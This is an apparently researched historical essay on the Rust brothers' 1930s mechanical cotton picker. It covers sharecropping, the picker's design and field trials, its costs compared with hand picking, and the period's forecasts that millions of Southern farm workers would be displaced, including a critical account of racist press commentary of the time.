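# The 1930s forecast that cotton-picking machines would displace millions of Southern farm workers, and what happened

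## Cotton picking and sharecropping before the machine

In 1935 and 1936 the Texas brothers John and Mack Rust demonstrated a machine that picked cotton, and newspapers, officials and the brothers themselves expected it to put millions of farm workers in the American South out of work within a few years. The Rusts' company went bankrupt, and International Harvester of Chicago began commercial production of pickers only in 1948. Machines picked a tenth of the American crop by 1951 and nine tenths about sixteen years later, according to the economic historians Heinicke and Grove (2008) in *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over*. Many workers had left the fields before the machines arrived in large numbers.

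The forecast was plausible on its face. In 1930 Southerners still picked almost the whole cotton crop by hand, and most pickers worked for a landowner under terms that made it hard to leave.

### Picking by hand

A cotton plant carries dozens of bolls, the pods in which the fibre grows around the seeds. The bolls open at different times, so pickers had to go over the same field repeatedly. The harvest lasted three to four months, according to *Modern business geography*, a textbook of the time. Pickers worked from sunrise to dusk with a break at noon. Parents and children moved down the rows together, stooping or on their knees, and the thorny husk under each boll cut their fingers, according to Invention & Technology's *The Machine That Killed King Cotton*. Pickers wadded the fibre from several bolls in the palm, then pushed it into a long sack they dragged behind them. Dirt and bits of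 leaf went in too. Wegerly (1920), who had a picking machine to sell, discussed this at length in *Stukenborg Mechanical Cotton Picking Machine*.

Pickers filled their sacks with seed cotton, which is fibre with the seed still in it. A machine called a gin separated the two, leaving about a third of the original weight as lint. So about 1,500 pounds of seed cotton made one 500-pound bale, the unit in which the trade counted the crop.

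Accounts differ on how long one person took to pick a bale. The journalist Matthews, in *Rust and Boll*, gives an average of about 100 pounds a day, or fifteen days per bale. The textbook gives about six days per bale, or 250 pounds a day. Other accounts mention ten-year-olds who picked 150 pounds a day and one experienced man who could pick 400, so these figures cannot all be averages.

Government labour statistics allow a rough check. Hopkins (1941), in *Changing Technology and Employment in Agriculture*, estimated that in Arkansas, Louisiana and Mississippi an acre of cotton took 116 hours of work in 1933–36 and a bale took 250, so a bale took a little over two acres. Work before the harvest took 60 to 65 hours an acre on the farms his survey covered in the Mississippi Delta (the flat plantation district along the river) and in the older sections to the east. That leaves 50-odd hours an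 acre for the harvest, or about 115 hours a bale. At that pace a picker gathered 13 pounds an hour and perhaps 130 in a ten-hour day. Matthews's figure is closer to this than the textbook's, which looks like what a strong picker could gather in a full field. The pay was about a dollar a day, sometimes less.

Cotton took more work than any other big field crop. In 1927–31 it required a national average of 85 hours of labor an acre, compared with 6.7 for wheat. *An American Dilemma* (Myrdal 1944) cites an estimate that 30 million acres of cotton provided about 255 million days of work a year, more than twice what the same land would have provided in corn.

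### Why planters kept families all year

Cotton needed the most labor twice a year, for chopping and for picking. Sowing, in March or April, mostly took mules and ploughs. Chopping meant thinning and weeding the young plants with hoes, and it lasted through spring and early summer. Picking began in July in southern Texas and in September or October elsewhere. There was much less to do between chopping and picking, and all winter.

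A planter who had families living on his land did not have to find day labourers at picking time, when his neighbours were looking for them too. Brannen, a student of plantation tenure, called using croppers in place of wage hands "a means of stabilizing the labor supply". Allen (1934), who quotes him in *Chattel Slavery*, was writing in a Communist monthly but agreed about the motive. Hopkins also noticed that farms tended to keep enough people from early in the season to cover the picking, and he listed this habit among the obstacles to saving labour. A planter had little to gain from a tractor that did a family's spring ploughing if he needed the same family in October. By 1936, 45 percent of the farms surveyed in two Delta counties had tractors, but the hours spent on hoeing and picking had hardly changed.

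Sharecropping contracts held families in place. After the Civil War, planters lacked the money to pay wages, so they gave former slaves, and soon poor whites as well, plots to work for a share of the crop. *The Economics of Cotton Farming* (Pytlak, 1939) describes the different arrangements. A sharecropper family supplied only its labour, while the landlord supplied the land, fuel, mules, tools and seed, and took half the cotton. A share tenant owned mules and tools, paid for most of the fertiliser, and gave up a quarter or a third of the crop. A cash renter paid a fixed sum and sold his cotton where he pleased. Nearly all the agreements ran for one year, and few landlords put them in writing.

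Landlords liked large families because women and children could pick, which meant paying fewer outsiders in the autumn. The arrangement also gave families some security. Myrdal considered croppers more secure than wage labourers because they had employment all year, though not always an income, while most wage labourers could count on full work only at the seasonal peaks.

### Debt, Jim Crow and schools

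Until the crop was sold, the family lived on the "furnish", food and supplies that the landlord or a merchant advanced against its share. Pytlak was a partisan writing in a Trotskyist magazine, but he took his figures from academic surveys. H. H. Wooten, who studied 588 croppers in North Carolina, calculated that in 1928 they paid about 21 percent a year on cash from the landowner, 53 percent on household supplies from him, and 71 percent on household supplies from a merchant with the landowner's guarantee.

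The landlord also kept the accounts and sold the cotton. In one story that Pytlak repeats, a tenant brings in five bales, and the landlord, after much figuring, tells him they exactly cover what he owes. When the tenant mentions a sixth bale still at home, the landlord complains that he must redo the sum to make it balance. On the plantations that T. J. Woofter surveyed, the average cropper family had $91 in cash after the 1934 settlement; 17 percent of families broke even and 13 percent ended the year with a loss.

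The law allowed landowners to hold a family until it had worked off its debt, according to the encyclopedia article on *Katharine DuPre Lumpkin and Dorothy Wolff Douglas*, who wrote about child labour in the 1930s. Not all landowners can have done this, because Pytlak reports that a third of all tenants in the United States moved at the end of each year. Families who moved mostly could not find different terms on the next plantation. Matthews adds that bargaining was dangerous because white planters had enormous coercive force over their tenants through widespread lynching and the Jim Crow laws, which segregated Black Southerners and stripped them of political power.

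Poor schooling also kept workers in the South, though more slowly. Heinicke and Grove report the economic historian Gavin Wright's argument that Southern politicians deliberately withheld education from people who might have used it to leave, and kept out federal intervention, to preserve a separate low-wage economy. As late as 1950, median schooling was 7.6 years in Louisiana and 8.1 in Mississippi. The intent is harder to prove, since a poor region with a small tax base would have had weak schools in any case. Either way, limited schooling made it harder for field hands to get factory jobs in the North.

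### The workforce in 1930

Myrdal took the following figures from the 1930 census. They cover all Southern farming, not only cotton, and leave out unpaid family workers, including most of the wives and children who picked cotton.

| Position in Southern agriculture, 1930 | Black | White | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners and managers | 183,000 | 1,250,000 | 1,433,000 |
| Cash tenants | 98,000 | 140,000 | 238,000 |
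| Other tenants, except croppers | 208,000 | 569,000 | 777,000 |
| Sharecroppers | 393,000 | 383,000 | 776,000 |
| Wage labourers | 511,000 | 603,000 | 1,114,000 |
| Total | 1,393,000 | 2,945,000 | 4,338,000 |

Croppers and other tenants together made up about 1.8 million households. Even at four people per household, that is over seven million people, which made talk of "millions" plausible. A great many of them, though not all, depended on cotton. Turner found in *Farm Tenancy Distribution and Trends in the United States* that half the farms of the South were cotton farms in 1930 and that tenants ran 73 percent of the country's cotton farms.

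Turner, an economist at the Department of Agriculture, also pointed out that, contrary to common belief, most tenants in the Cotton Belt had been white since at least 1925. Black tenants were the majority in some districts, including the Delta and the Black Belt of Mississippi and Alabama. In 1930, 56 percent of Black tenants in the Cotton Belt were croppers, compared with 38 percent of white tenants.

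The census definition of a farm affects every later count. The census treated each cropper's plot as a farm and the cropper as a farmer, though people in the cotton districts generally did not. When a planter turned his croppers into day labourers, the census therefore counted fewer farms, even if the same people went on picking the same rows.

### Why the machines failed

Wheat harvesting was mechanized long before cotton picking. Cyrus McCormick's reaper dates from the 1830s, and by the late 1920s the combine, which cuts and threshes in one pass, had almost entirely displaced the seasonal workers who followed the grain harvest north. Hours of labour per acre of wheat fell by nearly half between 1909–13 and 1927–31. Over roughly the same years, labour per acre of cotton fell by a fifth, and much of that decline came from the spread of the crop into western Texas and Oklahoma.

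Cotton is harder to harvest by machine than wheat, mainly because the plants differ. A wheat harvester can cut everything in its path because the whole stand is ripe, and it only has to keep the grain together. A cotton machine must take the fibre from the open bolls and leave the closed ones unharmed for the next pass. It must also avoid collecting leaf and stem, which discolour the lint and lower its price.

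Samuel Rembert and Jedidiah Prescott of Memphis obtained the first patent on a cotton harvester in September 1850, for cylinders and disks on horizontal shafts, according to Gas Engine Magazine's *The History of Cotton Strippers*. Over the next hundred years inventors took out more than 1,800 such patents, by the count in Living History Farm's *Cotton Harvesting*. Some tried suction through hoses from a vacuum tank, and others tried electrically charged belts that the lint was supposed to cling to. Strippers, which drag the plant through teeth, worked in Texas, where the stalks are short and thin, but were no use on the tall, leafy plants of the Delta.

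The remaining approach was the spindle, a thin rod that enters the boll and turns, winding the fibre onto itself. Peter Haring of Goliad, Texas, spent much of the 1890s on a machine with picking points, and the McCormick company agreed to test it. After four or five runs down one row, the technicians could not tell whether it had picked anything. Angus Campbell of Chicago built a spindle machine in 1889 and took improved versions south every year for two decades, but the cotton they picked had too much trash in it. "That cotton ain't clean enough for a dog to lie on," one onlooker told him. Such failures discouraged planters, and in 1910 the magazine *The World's Work* reported that they believed in the hand picker's supremacy as firmly as in the infallibility of the Democratic Party.

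Some historians think mechanical difficulty explains at most half of the delay. Wright argues that cheap labour led the South to choose labour-intensive methods, so the region never developed the engineers who might have adapted machines to its own crop. James Street argued in 1957 that Southern institutions had done more than technical difficulty to slow the mechanisation of cotton since the arrival of the tractor. This is persuasive for ploughing and cultivating, where the equipment existed but farmers did not use it. It is much less persuasive for picking, because the company that tried hardest to develop a picking machine in the 1920s was based outside the South and had enough engineers.

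International Harvester, McCormick's successor, was selling tractors and wanted a picker to go with them. Clarence Hagen, its chief engineer, started work on a suction picker in 1922. In September 1924, near Dallas, he tested a mule-drawn machine, with four hoses each handled by a man, against an experienced field hand. After an hour the field hand was more than fifty yards ahead and his cotton was cleaner. Management blamed the men handling the hoses and decided that a practical machine would have to work without them.

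So Hagen turned to spindles, for which the company had bought Campbell's patents. A barbed spindle gripped the cotton well, but the doffer, a kind of large comb, could not strip the cotton off it. A smooth spindle released the cotton easily but hardly gripped it. Hagen varied the length and diameter, tapered the tips and serrated the edges, but a paste of sap, dirt and fibre always built up until someone scraped it off with a pocket knife. Time's *Cotton Sucker* nonetheless reported that the company had an effective cotton picker for sale.

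Hagen then learned of a patent application that John Rust had filed in 1928 for a spindle that ran wet. He tried it and found that enough water also kept the spindles clean. He had started building twenty experimental machines when the stock market crashed, and he shut the project down.

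## The Rust brothers' picker and its field trials, to 1936

The stock market crash ended Hagen's work on wet spindles, but John Rust and his brother Mack kept building their wet-spindle picker through the Depression with money from relatives, a socialist colony and eventually cotton planters.

### John and Mack Rust

John Rust (1892–1954) grew up near Necessity, Texas, the seventh of eight children of a farmer who also taught school. As a boy he built a steam engine and a clockwork airplane, neither of which worked. He also built a suction cotton picker, which he hoped would catch boll weevils as well, but it failed too, according to Invention & Technology. He and his brother Mack, who was seven or eight years younger, picked the family's cotton on their knees. John later told Time that they decided then to invent a machine for the job.

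Their parents died when John was 16. Mack went to live with a sister, and John drifted through Texas, Oklahoma and Kansas as a farm hand. At a Socialist Party event an organizer gave him two books, *Men and Mules* and *Introduction to Socialism*, and Matthews dates John's move to the left from these. John joined a coal-mining cooperative in Oklahoma, where about 200 people lived as equals until it broke up for lack of skilled miners. In 1928 he ran for the US Senate in Texas as a Communist and got 114 votes. The brothers hoped to end hand picking without ruining the people who lived by it, and their later plans for controlling the machine grew out of these politics.

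By 1920 John Rust had finished a correspondence course in automotive engineering and drafting, which got him a job in Wichita with Ira Marriage, who was trying to build a better wheat combine. One night in 1927 he remembered that cotton used to stick to his fingers when he picked it in the morning dew, and that his grandmother had wetted the spindle of her spinning wheel. He got out of bed and found a nail and some absorbent cotton. "I licked the nail and twirled it in the cotton," he wrote, and the cotton wound onto the nail.

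He left his job and moved in with his sister Jennie in Weatherford, Texas, who let him set up a shop in her garage. Friends and relatives lent or invested about $4,500. Mack, who had a mechanical engineering degree from the University of Texas and some experience at General Electric, joined him in 1928.

The brothers kept running out of money and moving to find more. In 1930 they went to the socialist colony at Newllano, Louisiana, which 64 Parishes' *New Llano Cooperative Colony* calls the longest-lived in America, and the colony invested in the machine. Wallace Clemmons, who ran a radio school in New Orleans, raised another $25,000 with his friends. The brothers chartered a company in New Orleans, and then planters at Lake Providence, in the cotton country of northern Louisiana, paid for further experiments. The brothers, who were socialists, thus came to depend on landowners whose plantation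 system their machine threatened. In 1935, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *John Daniel Rust (1892–1954)*, they settled in Memphis and founded the Rust Cotton Picker Company.

### How the machine picked

In 1930 the brothers applied for a patent on an improved version of John's 1928 design. Google Patents' *Cotton picking machine* describes the mechanism in detail. A tractor drove between two rows of cotton with a picking unit on each side. Inside each unit, an upright belt of slats, held between an upper and a lower chain, travelled round a long, narrow loop, with one side facing the plants and the other facing away. Rows of smooth spindles stuck out from the slats.

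As the belt came round the front of the unit, each spindle brushed past a canvas pad that a perforated tube kept wet. The spindle then moved into the plant, where a small roller on its inner end ran along a strip of springy material and turned it. Fibre from any open boll the spindle touched stuck to the wet surface and wound on. Thin fins of sheet iron kept the tips of neighbouring spindles from twisting up the same fibres.

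The belt then drew the spindle out of the plant and carried it round to the far side of the loop. There the roller met another strip, which turned the spindle backwards about one revolution while a spring pressed on the cotton to keep it from turning, and this loosened the cotton. Two moving ribbons, one above and one below each row of spindles, slid from the base of the spindles towards the tips and pushed the cotton off. It fell into a chamber, and a fan sucked it up a pipe into a container. The machine did not cut the plant, so the closed bolls could stay on it and ripen.

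The brothers evidently expected trouble with the spindles. They designed wedge-shaped guides to steer bent ones back into line, and a removable panel so that a mechanic could replace a damaged spindle.

The smooth spindle released cotton more easily than Hagen's barbed one, but sometimes it let go too early and dropped the cotton on the ground. Charles R. Berry of Greenville, Mississippi, wrote in Time's *Letters, Apr. 6, 1936* (1936) that most inventors had given up smooth needles for barbed ones because the smooth ones dropped so much cotton. International Harvester also chose barbs for the machine it finally put into production.

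Berry went further and denied that the wet spindle was the Rusts' idea. Almost every inventor of a spindle picker had tried it, he wrote, and the patent on it had expired many years before. He did not identify that patent. One earlier claim exists, but it was only six years old when he wrote, so it cannot be the one he meant. In May 1924, almost four years before John Rust filed, H. N. Berry, also of Greenville, applied for a patent on a picker with smooth, tapering fingers that wiped against an oily pad before they entered the plant. Like the Rusts' spindles, the fingers spun one way to pick and the other way to release. The text is in Google Patents' *Cotton picker*. It is not known whether the two Berrys were related.

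H. N. Berry wrote in his patent that inventors had until then needed to roughen their picking fingers, which casts some doubt on the letter's claim that almost all of them had already used smooth wet ones. Both sources may be biased, since Berry had reason to present his idea as new and the letter-writer resented a rival's publicity. The Rusts' claim to have been first with a moistened smooth spindle is nonetheless weak. They may well have been the first to use water, and they were the first to pick a bale in a day.

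### The trials

The first test, in Weatherford, used ten artificial stalks standing on a board, each with ten tufts of cotton. The machine picked 97 of the 100 tufts. Invention & Technology reports that it did far worse on a real row in a field, but gives no figure. The artificial stalks were upright, with clean tufts, few if any leaves, and no branches lying along the ground.

The brothers' machine picked a bale of cotton in one day at Waco, Texas, in 1931, which no machine had done before. In 1933 they took an improved version to the Delta Experiment Station, an agricultural research centre at Stoneville, Mississippi, where it picked five bales in a day in front of journalists. William Ayres, who ran the station, called it "the missing link in the mechanical production of cotton".

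Invention & Technology gives the machine's 1933 output as 2,500 pounds and compares it with two weeks' work for a field hand. But the 2,500 pounds is lint, and the field hand's work is measured in seed cotton. The machine picked about 7,500 pounds of seed cotton, much more than anyone could pick by hand in two weeks.

The demonstration that made the brothers famous took place on 31 August 1936 (University of Memphis Libraries, *Rust cotton picker, Mississippi, 1936*, 2021). Hundreds of planters, ginners, bankers, scientists and officials came to a private farm chosen by the Stoneville station. Mack ran the machine while John was in the Soviet Union, which had bought two of the ten pickers the brothers had built so far. Time's *Picker Problems*, the fullest report, describes a tractor pulling the machine up and down 300-yard rows at three miles an hour. The machine gathered 400 pounds of cotton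 in one hour, cost a dollar an hour to run and did not damage the plants.

The Rust picker also knocked cotton to the ground, missed open bolls, and took in more leaf and trash than hand pickers did. Nobody measured any of this, but onlookers guessed that the machine got 50 to 75 percent of the cotton on its first trip down a row and 80 to 95 percent after a second, and that the extra trash would lower the price by $3 to $7 a bale.

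Even the 400 pounds looks low for that field, which observers expected to yield close to a bale an acre. With rows about three and a half feet apart, a machine picking one row at three miles an hour covers roughly an acre and a quarter in an hour. If it picked only half the cotton, it should have gathered over 900 pounds. Many bolls may still have been closed at the end of August, or the crew may have spent much of the hour turning the machine and emptying bags. Either way, the rate was about half what five bales in a ten-hour day would require, so the 1936 machine did not improve on the output of 1933.

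The planters who watched disagreed about the machine. One Mississippi grower did not want a machine that wasted so much cotton; another was pleased that he would no longer have to beg for pickers. Ayres now called the machine unfinished but thought the Rusts were on the right track. Oscar Johnston, who managed a 10,000-acre plantation nearby, told reporters it was "basically practical" but needed improvements. Mack Rust replied in Time that it was already better as a cotton picker than the Model T had been as an automobile when Ford first sold it. Most Southern newspapers were hostile to the machine whether it worked or not.

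The station later judged machine harvesting more harshly. It "was not successful" in the early studies, according to Mississippi State University's *The Station Continues to Grow*, because the leaves stained the fibre green and too much trash came in with it. Researchers there then looked for ways to take the leaves off the plants before picking. The university dates these studies to the time of Homer McNamara, who was superintendent in 1937, so the events of 1933 and 1936 were probably demonstrations for visitors more than experiments.

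### How many hand pickers one machine could match

John Rust told Time that his machine would do the work of 50 to 100 men. The number depends equally on the trial and on how fast the men pick. If a hand picker gathers 100 pounds a day, as Matthews has it, a machine that picks one bale a day does the work of 15 men, and one that picks five bales does the work of 75. Matthews gives the figure of 75 for the 1931 machine, but it applies to 1933.

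The table also shows the same calculation for faster hand pickers, using the 130 pounds a day that Hopkins's figures imply, the 250 in *Modern business geography*, and the 400 that one experienced man could pick. The 1936 figures rest on the assumption that the machine could have kept picking 400 pounds an hour for ten hours.

| Hand picker's day (seed cotton) | Waco 1931, 1 bale a day | Stoneville 1933, 5 bales a day | Stoneville 1936, 4,000 pounds a day |
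|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pounds | 15 | 75 | 40 |
| 130 pounds | 12 | 58 | 31 |
| 250 pounds | 6 | 30 | 16 |
| 400 pounds | 4 | 19 | 10 |

Rust's range of 50 to 100 therefore holds only if the machine's best day is compared with a slow or average hand picker. Oliver Carlson made a bigger claim in the 1935 *American Mercury* article that brought the brothers national attention. He reported that the machine picked more in seven and a half hours than a good hand picker did in a season of three and a half months. If he had the five bales of 1933 in mind, his "good" picker averaged less than 85 pounds a day, working six days a week, which is less than a ten-year-old could pick.

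All these ratios also count the machine as one worker, though somebody had to drive it, and they leave out the people who would have to pick the cotton it missed.

### What pounds per day leave out

The machine looked much less impressive on cost per bale, which was what mattered to a planter. At 400 pounds an hour and a running cost of a dollar an hour, picking the 1,500 pounds of seed cotton in a bale cost $3.75. The loss of grade added $3 to $7, for a total of $6.75 to $10.75, not counting the price of the machine.

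Hand picking could be cheaper than that. In August 1935 cotton pickers in Lowndes County, Alabama, went on strike for a dollar per 100 pounds. They had been getting 40 cents, according to Jackson's *You Can Kill Me But You Can Never Scare Me* (1935). Jackson was secretary of the Share Croppers Union and hardly neutral, but he had little reason to misreport the rate his own members were refusing. At 40 cents, a bale cost $6 to pick by hand, so a planter paying that rate would have lost money using a Rust picker even if he had got it free. At the dollar the strikers wanted, a bale would have cost $15, and the machine would have saved him between $4 and $8. The hand wage above which the machine was cheaper was therefore somewhere between 45 and 72 cents per 100 pounds, plus enough to cover the machine's purchase price.

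That calculation is for the rich land at Stoneville. The national average yield was about a third of a bale an acre. On average land the machine would pick about a third as much cotton an hour, so the running cost would rise to about $11 a bale. With the loss of grade, even a dollar per 100 pounds would barely have justified the machine. This supports the visitors who thought it might pay on large, flat, fertile plantations but would do poorly on small or hilly farms.

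After two passes, the machine still missed 5 to 20 percent of the cotton, or 25 to 100 pounds of lint for every bale grown. The second pass cost as much to run as the first but picked much less. Hand pickers missed some cotton too, but nobody at Stoneville compared their losses with the machine's.

The purchase price is the hardest part of the cost to judge, because a planter had to spread it over all the bales the machine would pick in its lifetime. Its share of the cost of each bale doubles if the machine runs 25 days a season instead of 50. The brothers ran the trials with an engineer at hand, so the trials did not show how many days a machine would last with an ordinary farm crew. John Rust himself was not convinced that it was durable enough to sell, but his company promised 500 machines for the 1937 harvest.

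## The forecasts of mass displacement, 1935–1937

By the time the Rusts promised 500 machines for 1937, journalists, sociologists and a member of Roosevelt's cabinet had spent two years predicting how a mechanical cotton picker would affect hand pickers. Their forecast combined five claims: that the machine worked, that planters would adopt it within a few years, that it would replace most hand pickers, that it would be the reason those pickers left the land, and that they would have nowhere to go. Many doubters disputed only one or two of these claims and accepted the rest.

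### The forecasts in order

Early in 1935 Oliver Carlson reported in the *American Mercury* how fast the Rust machine could pick cotton. In January 1936, seven months before planters gathered at Stoneville to see the machine, the magazine published his article "The South Faces Disaster". It predicted that the picker would wipe out small planters and throw millions of helpless Southerners out of work.

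Newspapers and magazines also warned of mass displacement. According to Matthews, the papers that Carlson alarmed included the *Jackson Daily News* of Mississippi. Its editorial writer asked readers to imagine 500,000 Black people in the state idling on porches and in the streets while machines picked the cotton. *Christian Century*, a Protestant magazine, expected the picker to create an army of Black drifters who would go north "in far greater numbers than at any time in the past".

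Much of this comment was racist. The *Daily News* writer worried about idle Black people in the towns rather than about how they would live, and the *Christian Century* writer called workers who had not yet lost their jobs irresponsible. According to *Time*, the Memphis *Commercial Appeal* ran a cartoon in which an old Black picker with an empty sack asks, in mock dialect, whose work he is going to do now. Such pieces hardly mentioned white croppers, though there were almost as many of them as Black croppers in 1930. *Southern Farm Tenancy* (1936) reports that the number of white tenant families in the cotton states grew by 200,000 during the 1920s.

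Rupert Vance, a sociologist at the University of North Carolina, made a more careful forecast in the journal *Occupations* in March 1936. If the Rust picker or one like it succeeded, he wrote, cotton would become much cheaper, farms would get larger, and there would be a "tremendous exodus" of tenants and labourers. Far fewer farmers would earn cash from cotton, and most of those who did would farm the level land of the Southwest.

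Charles Berry, the letter-writer from Greenville who disputed the Rusts' claim to the wet spindle, was unusual in giving a date. In April 1936 he told readers of Time that machines would harvest a large proportion of the South's cotton within five years. He thought Black pickers should welcome this because he believed every earlier labour-saving machine had eventually raised the standard of living of the workers it replaced. Machines did not pick a tenth of the American crop until 1951.

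The largest cluster of forecasts came in September 1936, just after the Stoneville demonstration. Robert Straus profiled the Rust brothers in *Harper's* and reported that they were emphatic that any machine that relieved human labour was a step in the right direction, however chaotic its introduction. *Forbes* wrote that the picker might ultimately displace a million or more sharecroppers, eliminate three quarters of the jobs in cotton growing, and send unemployed Black field workers to the industrial cities. It also expected the South to get rid of five million horses and mules, which would end the market for the feed grown on millions of acres.

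The same month, Secretary of Agriculture Henry Wallace spoke at Tuskegee, Alabama. According to Time, he said that if the picker ever came, it would call for serious thinking about the human consequences. He said a man familiar with the South had told him that the first effects might be "the displacement of over half a million tenant families". Wallace did not name the man or explain the estimate, but it was the most official one anyone had given.

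The estimates grew in 1937. In February Edwin Embree, who ran the Rosenwald Fund, a charity that built schools for Black Southerners, asked an audience in Atlanta what would become of the half-million to a million families no longer needed as cotton tenants. He blamed the surplus on bad economics and degrading social conditions as well as the machine. In April Ralph Hon, in the *Southern Economic Journal*, quoted a new estimate from Vance that larger holdings and a lower demand for labour would lead to "a primary and secondary migration" of six to seven million people from the South.

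### What the "millions" counted

These numbers are hard to compare because some writers counted families, some counted people, and some counted "sharecroppers", which could mean either. *Southern Farm Tenancy* equates 200,000 tenant families with about a million persons. The table uses the same ratio of five people to a family.

| Forecaster | What he or it counted | In people |
|---|---|---|
| *Jackson Daily News* | 500,000 idle Black Mississippians | 500,000 |
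| Wallace's informant, September 1936 | over 500,000 tenant families | over 2.5 million |
| *Forbes*, September 1936 | a million or more sharecroppers | 1 million, or 5 million if it meant families |
| Embree, February 1937 | 500,000 to a million tenant families | 2.5 to 5 million |
| Vance, quoted in April 1937 | 6 to 7 million migrants | 6 to 7 million |

The 1930 census counted about 3.2 million farm operators in the South, half of them on cotton farms. If tenants ran 73 percent of those cotton farms, as they did nationally, about 1.2 million tenant families, or six million people, grew cotton there. Wallace's informant therefore expected about two in five of these families to be displaced. Embree's upper figure amounted to more than four in five.

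The *Forbes* number cannot refer to cropper families, because the entire South had only 776,000 of them. It must have included either wives and children or other tenants. The *Daily News* figure must include wives and children, because it covers only one state, and 500,000 is more than a third of all the Black farmers and paid farm labourers in the South.

Vance's forecast of six to seven million is the hardest to justify. That is about as many people as there were in all the tenant families on cotton farms, or more. He must have been adding other people, probably wage labourers and the "secondary" migrants, perhaps merchants and others who depended on the farm families' trade. Even with them included, the forecast would be right only if almost nobody stayed.

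None of these figures measures the number of picking jobs. Thirty million acres at a third of a bale each produced roughly ten million bales. A picker who gathered 130 pounds a day needed eleven or twelve days for a bale, so the harvest took about 115 million days of work. That is steady work for 1.1 to 1.5 million people over three or four months of six-day weeks. Several times that many picked at some point in the season, because planters counted on wives and children to pick too. "Millions" was therefore about right for the people who picked cotton or depended on someone who did, but too high for the number of full-time jobs.

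### Whether the machine worked

Oscar Johnston, the best-known sceptic at Stoneville, ran the plantation of the British-owned Delta & Pine Land Company, which Time called the largest cotton plantation in the world. He had about 3,000 Black workers there, got along with them and wanted to keep them. He also sold his high-grade cotton above the market price, so leaf and trash in the lint would have cost him more than it cost most growers. He thought the picker could succeed only if makers, growers and ginners cooperated closely, but he did not doubt that its success would be "the death knell for family-size farms and for tenants". Archibald Toler, another Mississippi manager, told reporters that he hoped the picker did not work.

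George Wolf, another doubter, noted in the *American Cotton Grower* in October 1935 that inventors had taken out 750 patents on picking machines since the Civil War, but none of the machines had proved successful in field tests. He also examined the thin margin between the costs of hand and machine picking. At Stoneville, E. C. Westbrook, a professor of agriculture in Georgia, told *Time* that he was reserving his opinion. A month later he wrote in the *Progressive Farmer* that the effect on tenants was purely a matter of speculation, but that farmers would adjust to this machine as they had to other labour-saving machines.

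Wolf was right that no picker had passed a commercial test, but the many earlier failures were weak evidence against the Rusts' machine, because most earlier machines had never picked a bale in a day. Mildred Barnwell, who made a field trip for *Textile World* in 1936, took the more defensible view that nobody could judge the machine until farmers had used it for several seasons. She expected "gradual motorization" rather than a violent upheaval.

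### How soon planters would use it

The engineers who knew most about picking machines expected the slowest change. E. A. Johnston, who ran engineering at International Harvester, had worked on pickers for more than thirty years. In March 1937 he told the trade press that a practical machine was at least several years off. He was confident that someone would build one and that it would replace some hand labour, but he expected its development, production and use to come "very slowly", and only the larger growers to profit from it for many years. Sydney McAllister, the company's president, said in a radio broadcast that October that wide use within the next generation depended mainly on how world markets affected the cotton industry.

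Both men had reasons to play down the danger. Their company sold tractors to the planters and was testing its own pickers, and the Southern press was hostile to the idea. They were still much closer to the truth than Berry, who also had an interest in a picker. By Matthews's account, International Harvester did not begin mass production until 1949, twelve years after Johnston's interview.

At its best, a Rust picker gathered five bales a day, or 250 bales in a fifty-day season. At that rate, the country would have needed 40,000 machines to harvest ten million bales, or 75,000 at the pace of the 1936 demonstration. These figures assume the rich land at Stoneville. Average land yielded a third as much cotton per acre, so it would have required roughly three times as many machines. The Rusts had built ten, and had promised 500 for 1937. If they had delivered all 500, and every one had matched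 the picker's best performance, the fleet would have picked a little over one percent of the crop.

The federal government took up the question of speed in two studies that summer. William Ogburn, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, directed the larger one, the National Resources Committee's *Technological trends and national policy* (1937). Ogburn's committee wanted a permanent board to track new inventions so that governments could plan for them, and it listed thirteen inventions to start with, including television, plastics, synthetic rubber and the mechanical cotton picker.

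The committee mostly raised questions about the picker, including whether the South's surplus labour would flood the cities of the North and West, and whether governments would act in time once the machine's spread was certain. It added that the effect on Black Southerners "may be catastrophic" and that the political system of the Southern states might change greatly. These passages appear in *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, a newspaper feature on the study. In them, the committee did not estimate how many workers would be displaced.

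It reported that nineteen inventions that came into use between 1888 and 1913 took an average of 24 years to go from the first working model or patent to the first practical use. Commercial success took another 14 years and important use another 12, for a total of fifty. That average was a useful warning against "within a few years", but it could not date the picker, because the answer depends on where the fifty years begin. Counting from Campbell's spindle machine of 1889 puts important use in 1939, while counting from John Rust's patent application of 1928 puts it in 1978. If the bale at Waco in 1931 is treated as the first practical use, commercial success falls in 1945 and important use in 1957, which is close to what happened. But nobody in 1937 had a good reason to choose that starting point over the others.

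The Works Progress Administration (WPA), the New Deal agency that hired the unemployed, published the other study in August. Kaplan (1937) explains that the agency had set up a research project the previous December to find out how much industrial techniques had recently changed and how this had affected employment. According to Hopkins, who ran the farm studies, the staff went through about 1,500 bulletins and other publications on farm work and surveyed some 4,300 farms in 58 areas. Specialists in crops, livestock and machinery spent more than a year gathering what was known about new methods.

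This approach worked well for tractors, which thousands of farmers already owned, but it could not measure how cotton pickers affected employment, because only a handful of farms had one. Horne and McKibben (1937), in *Changes in farm power and equipment, mechanical cotton picker*, instead judged the machines' prospects by tracing the development of strippers and of spindle machines like the Rusts'. They did not expect machine picking to greatly change the labour that cotton needed within a few years. They were sure that it eventually would, and that it would also shift where cotton was grown and hurt or help croppers and labourers in the process. Most journalists had not separated the short-term effects from the eventual ones. Eugene McKibben was an agricultural engineer, and neither he nor Horne had a machine to sell, which makes their forecast the most trustworthy of the group.

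### How many pickers it would replace

By Hopkins's figures for Arkansas, Louisiana and Mississippi, the harvest took 50-odd of the 116 hours of work that an acre of cotton needed, so even a machine that eliminated all the harvest labor would have removed a little under half of the work. The *Forbes* estimate that three quarters of the jobs would go could therefore be right only if machines did the chopping too. Eugene Butler of the *Progressive Farmer* considered mechanical choppers and pickers together in September 1936. He thought they might displace workers temporarily and lead to overproduction, but would probably benefit the South in the long run, and he called getting women and children out of the fields a tremendous social achievement.

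The share of hours probably understates the effect on families, though. A planter with a reliable picking machine would no longer need to keep a family all year for the autumn harvest, and he could hire day labour for the chopping. Johnston and Vance could therefore expect the tenant system to collapse even without a chopping machine.

*Business Week* reported in October 1937 that people in the trade now expected less displacement than they had feared, because growers had always been short of hands at picking time. That year planters in the Delta had brought in thousands of Mexicans. But a region short of workers for a few weeks in autumn could still have too many for the rest of the year. The first machines might replace outside pickers before resident families, but the families were still at risk.

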